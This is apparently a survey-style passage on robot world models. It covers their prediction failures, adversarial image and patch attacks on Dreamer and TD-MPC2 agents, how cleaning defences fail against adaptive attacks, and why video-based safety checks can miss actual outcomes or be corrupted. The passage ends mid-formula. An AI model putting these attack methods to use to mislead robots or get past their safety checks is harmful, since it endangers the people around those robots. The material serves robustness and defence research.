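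In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in simulation. They trained six world models on expert demonstrations of 50 tasks and tested them on 1,750 action sequences. These included expert actions, expert actions replayed from a different starting state, slightly perturbed expert actions, actions from a learned policy, and actions sampled from all feasible movements. They then ran each sequence in the simulator to get the true result.

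All six models did worse on the non-expert actions. An error measure that combines the gripper's position and rotation rose by 0.010 to 0.035 metres, and the share of visibly broken videos rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Training on a wider range of actions cut the main error score by almost half for the model Motus and by about a quarter for the model DreamDojo.

### Tracking the arm and tracking the object

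The test by Chen and colleagues concerns the robot's own movement, which follows fairly directly from its commands. The robot's effects on the objects it touches are harder to predict. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of these effects against recordings of real robots. Each world model received the first camera image of an episode and all the commands the robot was then given, and had to generate the rest of the episode without any further images.

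The 335 test episodes cover picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. The episodes with a human operator last about two minutes each, and about 40% of the attempts in them fail. Duan and colleagues tested seven models, five of them on robots and three on recordings of human hands, with Cosmos 3 in both groups.

Cosmos 3 predicted the robot arm's motion much more accurately than the object's. In the first 30 seconds, it scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object on a 0-to-100 scale of how well the predicted motion matched the recording. An older model, IRASim, scored 78.8 and 29.1. Every model was less accurate for objects than for the robot or human hand, and this was true for every robot. In one drawer-pulling episode, the predicted arm stayed close to the real one, but the video showed the drawer open after the real robot had closed it. In a fruit-picking episode,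 the real gripper missed the fruit, but the model predicted a successful grasp. A planner relying on that prediction would have treated the failed attempt as a success.

Predictions also got worse over time. The combined score, which averages the correctness of the outcome, the motion and the appearance, fell as follows on the main robot:

| Model | First 30 seconds | Full episode |
|---|---|---|
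| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 |

Cosmos 3 was second best for the first minute, but IRASim overtook it at 70 seconds. A developer who relied on a short test could choose the wrong model for long tasks. Predicting two minutes ahead without a fresh image is a much harsher test than a planner faces if it takes a new image after every action. It is closer to running a policy through a whole task inside the model.

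GE-Sim 2.0 draws the commanded position of the gripper onto the image, which may explain its lead, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure. The scores seem reasonable, because when 119 people compared pairs of predictions with the real recording, their preferences matched the benchmark's measures 88% to 93% of the time.

Tests on a second robot, YAM, give some indication of what happens when the physics changes. GE-Sim 2.0 scored 65.8 on YAM in the first 30 seconds, and its lead over the next best model shrank from 19.9 points to 6.8. But the scenes, cameras and training data also differed, so the result does not isolate the effect of a different body.

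### The bias towards success

Most robot demonstrations succeed, so an object in the training data almost always rises after the gripper closes on it. A model that learns this regularity will predict a lift even when the gripper is slightly out of place. *MiraBench* (2026), another benchmark for robot world models, calls this optimism bias. In one of its tests, the instruction described a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but the video model Wan2.2 showed the carton leaving the table.

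Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, studied what world models predict when a grasp goes wrong. They took successful grasps in a simulator and shifted, rotated or mistimed them, so that many objects tipped over, slid away or slipped out of the gripper. They compared five pretrained models with a baseline that repeats the first frame, which amounts to predicting that nothing will move. The best model's error in object motion was only 10.4% lower than the baseline's, and two models did worse than the baseline.

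So a model with this bias may wrongly predict a successful grasp, but often it predicts that the object stays near its starting position when the robot actually pushed it. The simulated images may also have been unfamiliar to the models, which would explain some of the error. But image quality and general capability don't seem to be the whole problem, because the smallest version of Cosmos 3 tested had the lowest object error, while the next size up tracked the gripper best.

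Xu and colleagues examined Cosmos Policy, a world-action model that also estimates how well a task will go. They collected 484 action sequences that had failed. After further training on the official data, the model rated 80% of them above 0.5 on a scale where higher values mean success. Its ratings separated failures from successes no better than chance.

The researchers then altered the actions partway through successful demonstrations, executed the altered versions, and added the results to the training data. In four training runs, the share of failures that the model rated as successes fell to between 30% and 43%. In the run with the lowest share, however, the model wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful sequences, up from 31%.

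The kind of failure in the training data mattered more than the number. With equal numbers of failures per task, training on altered demonstrations produced an average difference of 0.124 between the ratings of successful and failed sequences, compared with 0.014 for training on failures from the robot's own fresh attempts. This fits the argument about "what if" questions, because the altered demonstrations show different actions leading from the same situation to different outcomes.

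### Does predicting the future make a robot more robust?

Robot policies provide the most systematic evidence on changed appearance. Many are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which map camera images and an instruction directly to actions. World-action models also predict the future, and most start from a video generator trained on a vast range of scenes. Their developers hope that this training will help in unfamiliar conditions. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) introduced DreamZero and reports that, on real robots, it generalises to new tasks and environments more than twice as well as leading VLAs.

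*Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in simulation, using *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a benchmark with a one-armed robot, and RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a two-armed counterpart built for the study. Both benchmarks apply seven kinds of change to tasks the policies have already learned. The table gives success rates in percent for π0.5, a strong VLA, and for the best world-action model on each benchmark.

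| Change | π0.5, two arms | LingBot-VA, two arms | π0.5, one arm | Cosmos-Policy, one arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 92.1 | 96.9 | 98.5 |
| Camera position | 45.6 | 28.9 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| Robot's starting pose | 27.6 | 36.2 | 77.5 | 63.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 74.4 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Lighting | 49.6 | 89.0 | 96.9 | 96.5 |
| Background | 71.7 | 91.3 | 94.6 | 88.9 |
| Image noise | 64.9 | 80.9 | 89.7 | 92.7 |
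| Object layout | 56.8 | 87.9 | 85.7 | 82.2 |
| All changes | 58.6 | 74.2 | 85.7 | 82.2 |

World-action models coped well with changes in lighting, image noise and layout. Cosmos-Policy removed the noise from the moving arm in its predicted images, although some unusual backgrounds badly distorted those images. The models had much more trouble with changes in geometry. Moving the camera cut LingBot-VA's success rate from 92.1% to 28.9%, and a different starting pose cut it to 36.2%. None of the seven changes affects physical properties such as weight or friction, so these benchmarks show little about how the models handle changed physics.

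The comparison does not isolate the effect of prediction, because the policies also differ in size and training data. π0.5 learned from an especially broad mixture of robot and web data, which may explain its lead on the one-armed benchmark. Prediction also takes time. The world-action models needed at least 4.8 times as long as π0.5 to compute a batch of actions, and LingBot-VA took 5.2 seconds in its two-armed configuration, compared with 63 milliseconds for π0.5.

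In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment on two world-action models with the same architecture, data and budget. Both learned to predict video, but only one could use its representation of the future when choosing actions. In familiar conditions, their success rates were 97.8% and 96.9%. Under the LIBERO-Plus changes, the model that could use this representation succeeded 67.7% of the time, and the other 53.8%.

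The system benefited even when the prediction was unfinished. This kind of video generator turns random noise into clear frames over several steps. On one group of tasks, a single step gave almost all of the improvement, and nine more added at most 1.8 percentage points. The network seems to compute something useful about the future before it produces a recognisable image of it.

*OpenWAM* (2026), by contrast, finds in its comparisons that world-action models fit familiar conditions better and VLAs generalise better to unfamiliar ones. The two results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues compared versions of one world-action model, whereas the strongest VLAs benefit from broad training data, and *OpenWAM* finds that enough varied data can make up for the weakness of either approach.

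The ranking also keeps changing. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that a newer world-action model scores 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points above π0.5. However, it still lists changed viewpoints and large scene rearrangements as unresolved.

### Backgrounds that take up capacity

A model can also learn too much about irrelevant details. Many world models learn by reconstructing the camera image, and the loss usually counts every pixel equally. An object that covers 20 by 20 pixels makes up only 0.6% of a 256 by 256 image. Zhao and colleagues note that contact between gripper and object also has little weight in training because it takes up little of the frame.

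If a television behind the robot plays the same clip repeatedly, learning the clip reduces the reconstruction error over a large part of the image. In a Dreamer-style model, it also adds little to the Kullback–Leibler penalty, because the prior can predict each frame before the posterior receives it. The objective therefore favors learning the clip, which leaves less capacity for the gripper and the object. Representing a random clip adds more to the penalty, because each new frame contains information that the prior did not predict.

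*RePo* (2023) trains the latent state to predict rewards and its own future instead of reconstructing the image, and limits how much other information from the image can enter. The researchers tested the method on simulated control tasks with video clips as backgrounds. They also had a small wheeled robot navigate a furnished room past two televisions playing random YouTube videos.

But a latent state that keeps only what helps to predict reward can lose the glass near the table-wiping robot along with the television.

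### Detours on a learned map

Sequence models showed a similar weakness before large robot world models became common. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. The models received an origin, a destination and the turns so far, and predicted the next turn. The training data included no map, so any map the models had was implicit in their parameters.

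The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal ones. A model trained on shortest routes completed 99% of trips without detours, but only 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of random replacement and 8% when the chance was 10%. A model trained on random walks still completed 74% of trips when the chance was 75%. Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so the first model's training data had no examples of recovering from one.

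Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed street maps from the models' outputs. Even the random-walk model's map contained many impossible streets, and they concluded that this model was far from having learned the real map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later found an accurate map inside the same model. They could read the current intersection from its internal activity with high accuracy. When they edited this activity to represent a different intersection, the model usually chose the correct turn from there.

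The random-walk model fails because it loses track of its position on the map. This happens mostly when a trip has lasted at least 60 moves and the destination is still at least 20 moves away. Only 0.1% of the states in training met both conditions. Strengthening the model's internal signal for the correct position raised the success rate on a detour test from 63% to 72%.

Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% of the intersections from the activity of a model trained on shortest routes. This model makes illegal turns because its internal map is poor, a more basic problem than that of the other model, which makes them because it loses track of where it is.

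### What an attacker gains by choosing the scene

Random changes understate what an attacker can do. Vafa and colleagues also tested detours that replaced a turn with the legal turn their model ranked lowest, which a real taxi could still take. When each turn had a 75% chance of being replaced, the model trained on random walks completed 51% of trips with these detours and 74% with random ones.

An attacker can make a robot fail by rearranging its surroundings. Suppose a model fails in 10% of ordinary-looking arrangements of a room. Someone who tries 20 independent arrangements on a copy of the system has an 88% chance of finding at least one that makes it fail. If the failure carries over to the real robot, the attacker only has to move the furniture. The camera image is genuine, so neither a limit on pixel changes nor a check for tampering offers protection. The robot would need to recognise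 that the scene is unfamiliar.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot approaching a hidden obstacle. If the world model's latent state loses the obstacle's position, the model may predict a clear path and the planner may choose it, leaving the robot too little time to stop. An attacker could create this situation by putting a screen in front of the obstacle.

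## What can an attacker achieve by slightly altering what the agent sees?

An attacker who can't rearrange the scene may still be able to alter the camera images that reach the agent. Changing each colour value by only a few steps can make the agent infer the wrong latent state while the image still looks normal to a person.

In a world-model agent such as Dreamer, the policy, the value function and the predictor all work from the same latent state, so one altered image can affect the action, the estimate of future reward and the memory carried into the next step. In a plain policy without memory, it affects only the action at that moment. For example, if an altered image shifts the apparent position of a cup by a few centimetres, a robot arm controlled by a world-model agent reaches for the wrong place, and the agent's next prediction also starts from the wrong position, even if the next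 image is genuine.

### Five objectives for the attacker

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks aimed at these different parts of the agent. It tested four Dreamer-type agents on 20 simulated tasks. Ten come from the MetaWorld benchmark, in which a robot arm presses buttons, opens windows or slides plates. The other ten come from the DeepMind Control Suite and include walking, balancing a pole and reaching for a target. The attacker had white-box access to the agents but could change only the images they received.

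For each image, the attacker looks for the change $\delta_t$ within the budget $\epsilon$ that maximises a chosen objective. Zhang and colleagues used five objectives:

- Policy divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{adv}})$, is the difference between the action probabilities the policy would give for the genuine image and those it gives for the altered one.
- Policy entropy, $\mathcal{H}(\pi_{\text{adv}})$, is the spread of the action probabilities. Maximising it makes the policy indecisive without pushing it towards any particular wrong action.
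- Value suppression, $-V(\tilde s_t)$, is the negative of the estimated future reward from the altered latent state $\tilde s_t$. Maximising it makes the situation look as unpromising as possible.
- Latent drift, $\|\tilde z_t - z_t\|^2 + \|\tilde h_t - h_t\|^2$, is the squared distance between the altered latent state, marked with tildes, and the one the genuine image would have produced. It counts both the random part $z_t$ and the memory $h_t$.
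- Dynamics consistency, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z_t) \,\|\, p(z_t))$, is the disagreement between the posterior, which uses the image, and the prior, which doesn't. Despite the name, the attacker maximises the inconsistency.

Of the five attack objectives, only latent drift and dynamics consistency require the agent to have a world model. The other three would also work against an agent with just a policy and a value function.

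### How much harm the attacks did

The study's main score averages performance over a range of budgets $\epsilon$, including zero, and over attacks of one or ten optimisation steps. A score of 1 means perfect performance at every budget. The table gives the scores of two of the agents, R2-Dreamer and Dreamer-InfoNCE.

| Change to the images | R2-Dreamer, MetaWorld | Dreamer-InfoNCE, MetaWorld | R2-Dreamer, Control Suite | Dreamer-InfoNCE, Control Suite |
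|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.873 | 0.930 | 0.819 | 0.763 |
| Policy divergence | 0.587 | 0.519 | 0.351 | 0.319 |
| Policy entropy | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.381 | 0.304 |
| Value suppression | 0.497 | 0.427 | 0.350 | 0.313 |
| Latent drift | 0.597 | 0.571 | 0.391 | 0.354 |
| Dynamics consistency | 0.651 | 0.656 | 0.421 | 0.382 |

Both agents performed fairly well under random noise, but every optimised attack did far more harm. On the Control Suite, even the weakest of the five attack objectives cut their scores to roughly half of what they were under noise. A test with random noise would therefore have greatly underestimated the harm an attacker could do.

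Good performance on unaltered images did not reliably predict robustness either. Without interference, the agent Dreamer-Pro succeeded in 97% of MetaWorld trials and R2-Dreamer in 98%. Under random noise, Dreamer-Pro scored only 0.626. Overall, it was the least robust of the four agents, and R2-Dreamer was the most robust. All four process images in the same way once trained, so Zhang and colleagues look for the cause in how the agents learned their latent states. R2-Dreamer's training discourages several parts of the latent state from carrying the same information, which may stop one small image change from disturbing many parts at once. Dreamer-Pro groups similar images around learned prototypes, and a small change may push an image from one group into another. The study did not test either explanation directly.

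The researchers counted how often each objective did the most harm across the 80 combinations of agent and task. Value suppression did the most harm in 32 cases, policy entropy in 28, policy divergence in 12, and latent drift and dynamics consistency in four each. These counts don't show how close some of the results were. On the Control Suite, R2-Dreamer scored 0.350 under value suppression and 0.351 under policy divergence.

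The counts also do not prove that the value function is the weakest component. A trained Dreamer agent's policy chooses actions directly from the latent state, without using the value function. An attack on the value estimate can therefore change the action only by changing the latent state, which the policy and value function share. The attack probably works because an image that produces a very low value estimate also leads the policy to act as if the situation were different. Wang and colleagues make the general point in their safety survey that knowing what an attacker optimised does not explain how the failure came about. They consider it an open question how much of the harm in this study occurred through a corrupted latent state.

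A small test by Zhang and colleagues fits the idea of a shared route, though it is weak evidence because it used a single frame from one task. They covered parts of the frame to find out which parts influenced the action. All five objectives reduced the influence of the region around the target, each by about a third on average.

### Changing which plan looks best

Some agents do compare predicted futures while they act, which gives an attacker a more direct way to influence their choice. Duan, Zhang and Luo (2026), in *TRAP*, optimised a patch that lowers the scores of the most promising parts of the imagined rollouts. If $J(o_t)$ is a predicted score based on the genuine image and $J(\tilde o_t)$ the score with the patch, the attack minimises

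$$\Delta J = J(\tilde o_t) - J(o_t)$$

over the high-scoring steps. A good plan can then fall behind a worse one even if most other predictions barely change. The paper calls this a backdoor attack, but the patch leaves the model's parameters untouched and nobody has planted anything in training.

The researchers tested the patch on DreamerV3 and on TD-MPC2, which searches over action sequences at run time. For TD-MPC2, a random patch reduced a simulated running robot's score by 9.3%, and the optimised patch reduced it by 98.4%. For a walking robot, the reductions were 1.9% and 92.4%. With the optimised patch, DreamerV3's scores on the same two tasks fell much less, by 22.8% and 18.5%. The run-time search may explain why TD-MPC2 is more vulnerable, although the two agents differ in many other ways.

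When Duan and colleagues removed the part of the objective that targets the best-looking steps, the attack nearly stopped working. They also found that the patch reordered the imagined rollouts instead of lowering all their scores equally. Both results suggest that the ranking matters, but the patch also alters the latent state from which every rollout starts, so the changed ranking may not be the only reason the attack works.

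The patch was conspicuous. It covered about 9% of the image and could change pixel values by up to 64 steps out of 255, whereas people often miss changes of 8 steps. On four Atari games, a random patch of this kind cut DreamerV3's score by 90% or more, and optimising the patch added little. The results on those games show that the agent is sensitive to any patch, but they provide almost no evidence about attacks on planning.

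### Early attacks, sparse attacks and memory

An attacker may not be able to alter every image, so *ARB4WM* tests attacks on part of an episode, using four Control Suite tasks and budgets of up to 0.12. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, this is about 31 steps out of 255. The scores below are averaged over the five objectives and over the budgets, including zero. An attack that destroyed all performance at every non-zero budget would therefore still leave a score of about 0.17.

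| Images attacked | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| First half of the episode | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Every second image | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Every fourth image | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Every sixth image | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Attacking the first half of the images, the second half, or every second image alters the same number of images, but attacking the first half did the most harm. Attacking every second image still worked well. Attacking every fourth or sixth image had little effect, with scores close to those under random noise.

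Zhang and colleagues explain this through the agent's memory. For small changes, the effect on the action $u_t$ is approximately

$$\Delta u_t \approx \sum_{k \le t} H_t\,\big(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{k+1}\big)\,B_k\,\delta_k.$$

Here $B_k$ measures how strongly the image at step $k$ affects the latent state, each $A$ measures how strongly one latent state depends on the previous one, and $H_t$ measures how strongly the action depends on the latent state. If each step halves the error, an image altered three steps ago has an eighth of its original effect. Each genuine image helps reduce the error in memory, because the encoder uses it to correct the model's prediction. If the attacker alters every second image, the next altered image arrives before the correction is complete. After three or five genuine images in a row, much less of the error remains.

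Memory is probably only part of the explanation. If the errors added up as in the formula, average harm would be roughly proportional to the number of altered images, but the measured harm falls faster than that as fewer images are altered. Under sparse random noise, R2-Dreamer scored about 0.96, which should be close to its score without any attack. Altering every image lowered that score by about 0.45 and altering every second image by about 0.22, but altering every fourth image lowered it by only 0.03. The task may also tolerate occasional mistakes, since three good actions can often make up for one bad one.

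It is similarly unclear why early attacks cause lasting harm. The researchers think errors remain in the agent's memory after the attack stops. But if a few genuine images are enough to correct the memory, it is hard to see how those errors could last for half an episode. The agent's physical situation could explain the harm equally well. A walker that falls during the attack is still on the ground when the attack ends, and it loses reward until it gets up. Resetting the agent's memory at the halfway point while leaving its body where it is could separate the two causes.

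### How long one altered input lasts

Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, studied memory on its own by altering only the first input and following the error for 30 steps. The measure is

$$\mathcal{A}_k = \frac{E_k^{\text{memory}}}{E_k^{\text{no memory}}},$$

where the numerator is the error at step $k$ in a network with memory and the denominator is the error in a network without memory that receives a fresh change of the same size at that step. Parmar calls an attack trajectory-persistent if this ratio is much greater than 1 after the first step.

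The ratio was 2.26 at the first step, 1.01 at the second, 0.02 at the fifth and about 0.0001 at the tenth, so the memory amplified the error briefly before the error faded. Parmar presents this result as support for trajectory persistence, but the result doesn't meet the paper's definition, because the ratio had dropped to about 1 by the second step. In a version with a random component in its latent state, the ratio started lower, at 0.65, and the error faded more slowly.

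The experiment was very small. The network received 32 numbers instead of images, and its weights were random, so it had not learned to remember anything. A trained agent may retain errors for longer, because many tasks require memory. Reward fell by only 0.0009 from a total of about −0.51. Parmar repeated the test on DreamerV3, but only on a debugging version with synthetic observations. The effect was again greatest at the start, and the action changed slightly.

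Parmar then fine-tuned the small network on altered first inputs, a form of adversarial training, which made it less sensitive to this kind of change. The ratio fell by 59.5% at the first step, from 2.26 to 0.92, and by 89.3% at the fifth. The paper reports no corresponding gain in reward, so the result does not show that the same training would make a working agent perform better under attack.

### Cleaning the image first

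A simple defence is to clean each image before the agent sees it. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and a median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Both can remove the fine patterns that many attacks rely on. Another option is to add random noise, which is meant to mask the attacker's changes.

*ARB4WM* measures how much of the lost performance a defence restores:

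$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{R_{\text{defended}} - R_{\text{attacked}}}{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{attacked}}}.$$

A value of 1 means the defence restores normal performance, 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative value means it lowers performance further. In tests on eight tasks, JPEG compression and median filtering helped the most, though neither restored normal performance. Adding noise helped little and sometimes made performance worse.

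These results came from attackers who didn't know about the defence. The researchers then ran adaptive attacks, which include the cleaning step in the optimisation to find changes that survive it. Under these attacks, JPEG compression and median filtering lost much of their benefit. The benefit of added noise shrank less, but only because it was so small to begin with.

The defences also worked better on some tasks than on others. Recovery was highest when the robot arm slid a plate, a task in which the large shapes in the image remain recognisable after cleaning. It was lowest when the agent balanced a pole on a cart, probably because cleaning blurs the thin pole and the agent needs to see its angle precisely.

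Duan and colleagues tried similar defences against their patch: JPEG compression, median filtering, blurring and reducing the number of colour levels. None stopped the attack. Blurring weakened it most, JPEG compression and median filtering weakened it less, and reducing the colour levels had almost no effect.

### Attacks without full access

Keeping a model's parameters secret offers limited protection if an attack computed on one model also works on another. Zhang and colleagues tested whether attacks carry over between agents on one task, in which a two-part arm has to reach a target. They computed image changes on one agent and showed the altered images to the other three.

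The changes often transferred to other agents. Attacks computed on Dreamer-InfoNCE caused an average loss (1 minus the score described earlier) of about 0.76 in the other agents, and those computed on the standard Dreamer caused about 0.55. Value suppression and policy entropy transferred best, and dynamics consistency worst. A disagreement between one model's prior and posterior may depend more on the details of that model, whereas agents trained on the same task assign low value to similar situations.

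These conditions favoured the attacker because the four agents had the same basic design, size, training budget and task. An attacker whose model differs much more from the target may do much worse. Someone who has the public version of a model that a company has fine-tuned could face conditions closer to those tested here.

*Adversarial Attacks Against World Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), by the same research group, had already studied partial access in tests on the original Ha and Schmidhuber agent and Dreamer. One of its attacks uses only the perception module, which turns images into latent states. The attacker doesn't need to know the policy, because a sufficiently wrong latent state misleads any policy that receives it. If a system combines a published vision network with a private predictor and policy, the public part may therefore be enough to compute an attack.

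A second attack in that study optimises changes across several frames together, so that the agent's memory and predictions carry the effect of one altered frame into later decisions. The paper calls the resulting failures hallucination-driven, meaning that the policy responds to a situation that exists only in the corrupted latent state.

### When a weak test makes an agent look robust

An agent may survive an attack because it is robust or because the attack was poorly chosen. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the choice of attack matters. Its program searches over types of attack and their settings, including the budget and the number of optimisation steps. It starts with settings that worked on similar tasks, tries them on the agent and uses the results to choose the next ones. A language model helps propose candidates.

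The researchers used this search to attack DreamerV3 on 26 Atari games and 20 Control Suite tasks, and compared it with random choice and an existing automated method. On the Control Suite, the search found attacks that reduced the score by 68% on average, compared with 35% for random choice and 32% for the existing method. On a harder version of the arm-reaching task, the two simpler methods reduced the score by only 6% and 9%, which would have made the agent look robust, but the search found an attack that reduced it by 86%.

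The choice of attack alone can greatly change the effect on an agent's score. For a simulated four-legged running robot, two standard gradient attacks slightly increased the score, another gradient-based method reduced it by 64%, and an attack designed for world models reduced it by 92.5%. No single attack was the most effective on every task, so a developer who runs only one can't tell whether an agent that withstands it is robust or the attack was poorly chosen.

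On Atari, the search reduced the score by 103% on average, compared with 50% for the better of the two simpler methods. Reductions can exceed 100% because some games allow negative scores. A single game, *PrivateEye*, raised the average with a reduction of 715%. Without it, the figures are about 79% and 42%, which is still a large difference.

Some of the advantage may come from larger image changes and longer running times. The budget for image changes was adjustable for every method, and in 14 of the 26 Atari games the best attack found by the search used 20 colour steps or more. The search also took about 120 minutes per Control Suite task, compared with 55 to 59 for the other methods. The study shows that a modest search can miss serious weaknesses, but not how much of the improvement comes from searching more cleverly.

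Even a thorough search can't establish that an agent is safe. In two tasks, the attacks changed about half of the agent's actions, but every method reduced the score by exactly zero, which suggests that the agent may have scored nothing to begin with. Where an agent does well, an attack outside the search space might still succeed.

Results from different studies are also hard to compare. On the easy version of the arm-reaching task, the attack that Guo and colleagues selected lowered DreamerV3's score by only 14%, whereas the transferred attacks in *ARB4WM* did far more harm on the same task. The two studies tested different agents, and the budgets in *ARB4WM* went up to 0.16, or about 41 colour steps, compared with 10 for Guo and colleagues.

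### From simulated images to real cameras

All of these attacks ran in simulation, mostly with white-box access. The agents were also small by current standards. Those in *ARB4WM* had about 12 million parameters and saw 64-by-64-pixel images. These scores therefore don't show how well a similar attack would work on a large video model that controls a real robot arm.

The most damaging attacks, which compute a new change for every image, also require a lot of access. The attacker has to intercept the video stream, optimise the change and pass on the altered image before the agent acts. Someone with that much control could also replace the image entirely, for example with an old recording. The main advantage of a small change is that people and monitoring software are less likely to notice it.

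A fixed patch is more practical because the attacker can compute it in advance and use it repeatedly. But Duan and colleagues tested a digital patch, overlaid at the same place in every image. A printed patch would have to work from different distances and angles, in changing light and through a real camera.

The closest physical evidence in the survey by Wang and colleagues concerns a driving system that predicts the movements of other vehicles. Lou and colleagues placed objects near a parked car so that laser-scanner readings misrepresented the car's recent motion. Using real sensor data they collected, they found that this false history changed both the system's prediction of the car's movement and its driving plan. No vehicle carried out the altered plan, so the experiment showed that physical objects can cause a bad planning decision, but not that they can cause a crash.

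## Does checking an action against the predicted future protect a robot?

Many world models can show their predictions as video, so a person or a program could check the predicted future before the robot moves and stop the robot if the video shows a glass falling or the arm hitting something. *GreenWAM* (2026), which introduces a world-action model, presents the model's video as a view of the outcome the policy predicts.

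Li, Yang and Wang (2026), in *BadWAM*, write such a check as

$$\text{safe} = M(\hat z_{t+1:t+K},\, g),$$

where $\hat z_{t+1:t+K}$ is the predicted future over the next $K$ steps and $g$ is the instruction. The action does not appear in the formula. The check can therefore protect the robot only if the prediction shows what the chosen action will really do, and only if this remains true when someone tampers with the inputs.

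### Predictions that do not match the action

World-action models differ in how they connect the predicted future to the robot's actions. A joint model generates both together. An inverse-dynamics model predicts the future and then infers which actions would bring it about. Other models learn to predict video during training but don't predict it when they control a robot.

Skipping the prediction can save time without lowering the success rate. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, built all three designs on the same video generator and tested them on the two-armed benchmark RoboTwin 2.0. The version that skips prediction succeeded in 91.8% of trials, compared with 90.6% for the joint version and 91.3% for the inverse-dynamics version. It needed 190 milliseconds per decision, less than a quarter of the time that existing models with run-time prediction take. *Kairos* (2026) recommends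 visible futures for inspecting a model, but also a design in which developers can switch off the video during deployment, which leaves no predicted future to inspect.

When a model does produce a video, it may not match the actions. *EVO-WAM* (2026) gives an example in which a simulated robot has to put a stapler on a scale. The predicted video shows the stapler on the scale, so a person checking it would approve the accompanying actions, but when the simulator executes them, the gripper fails to grasp the stapler.

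*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) found that the gap between the future a model predicts and the actions it generates can widen during training. Between 500 and 15,000 training steps, the share of predicted videos that showed a completed task rose from 18% to 50%. A separate world model, given the generated actions, predicted success in only 6% to 13% of cases throughout. Both figures are predictions, so they don't show how often the robot would really have succeeded, but at least one of the two must often have been wrong.

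Other evidence is more favourable. *Cosmos 3* reports that its robot policy's predicted videos closely matched what happened in a simulator absent from its training data. The videos scored 23.19 decibels on a standard measure of image similarity, which corresponds to a typical error of about 18 colour steps out of 255. Because the measure averages over the whole image, a small object in the wrong place hardly affects it. In one failed episode described in *GreenWAM*, the predicted video correctly showed the blocks ending up in the wrong order, so a check could have caught the mistake. In another failed episode, the predicted scene drifted away from the real one.

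Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, measured how well the predicted future agreed with the real observation after the robot had acted, and used this agreement to tell successful episodes from failed ones. The AUC was 0.77 for Cosmos-Policy, a joint model, and 0.88 for LingBot-VA, an inverse-dynamics model, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These figures are somewhat inflated because they include only tasks on which successful episodes had the higher average agreement. On the remaining tasks, failed episodes had the higher agreement, often because the robot had stopped making progress and a scene in which nothing moves is easy to predict.

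### Predicting the result of the proposed action

A better check gives the proposed action to the predictor as an input. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach. The robot's policy proposes 16 commands at a time, and a video component predicts the result of those commands. A small separate network then estimates the risk from the predicted images, the current camera views, the robot's position and the commands. If the estimated risk is too high, the robot retreats a little and the policy tries again. The whole check takes 32 milliseconds.

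In 400 simulated trials, the check reduced the share with a hazardous event, such as a collision or a dropped object, from 27.0% to 10.8%. On a real robot arm, it reduced the number of hazardous runs from 43 to 6 out of 60. The researchers also tried versions of the risk network with other information about the future:

| Information available to the check | Simulated trials with a hazard |
|---|---|
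| No check | 27.0% |
| Current views and commands, no predicted images | 16.8% |
| The policy's ordinary predicted future | 14.8% |
| The future predicted for the proposed commands | 10.8% |

Much of the benefit comes from training the risk network on labelled hazards, because the network prevents many hazards without any predicted images. Adding the future predicted for the proposed commands improves its accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, compared with only 1.1 points for the ordinary predicted future. The gain is largest for slips and falls, which are hard to recognise from the commands alone. The check worked less well on four tasks absent from the network's training data, where it reduced hazardous trials from 29.8% to 17.3%.

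These experiments used ordinary hazards and no attacker. An altered camera image would reach the policy, the video component and the risk network at the same time. In their safety survey, Wang and colleagues warn that shared representations can make several parts of a system fail together, and that an evaluator can be trusted only if it is sufficiently independent of what it evaluates. But Shan and colleagues found that a check based on a separately trained world model was less accurate than one based on the policy's own video component, which had the same design (87.6% compared with 89.7%).

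### Corrupting the predicted video

An attacker can ruin a predicted video by altering a single image. In *BadWorld*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2026) attacked two video world models, Astra and Matrix-Game 2.0, which generate a scene from a starting image and a series of controls. Astra's controls are continuous camera movements, while Matrix-Game 2.0 uses discrete game actions. The attack is white-box, but the attacker does not need to know the true future or which controls the user will choose.

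At each step from random noise to clear frames, a network in these models predicts a velocity, which determines how the frames should change. The most effective attack makes this velocity as small as possible, so that much of the noise remains. In simplified notation, the full method solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta}\; \max_{\tau}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(x+\delta,\tau)\big\|^2,$$

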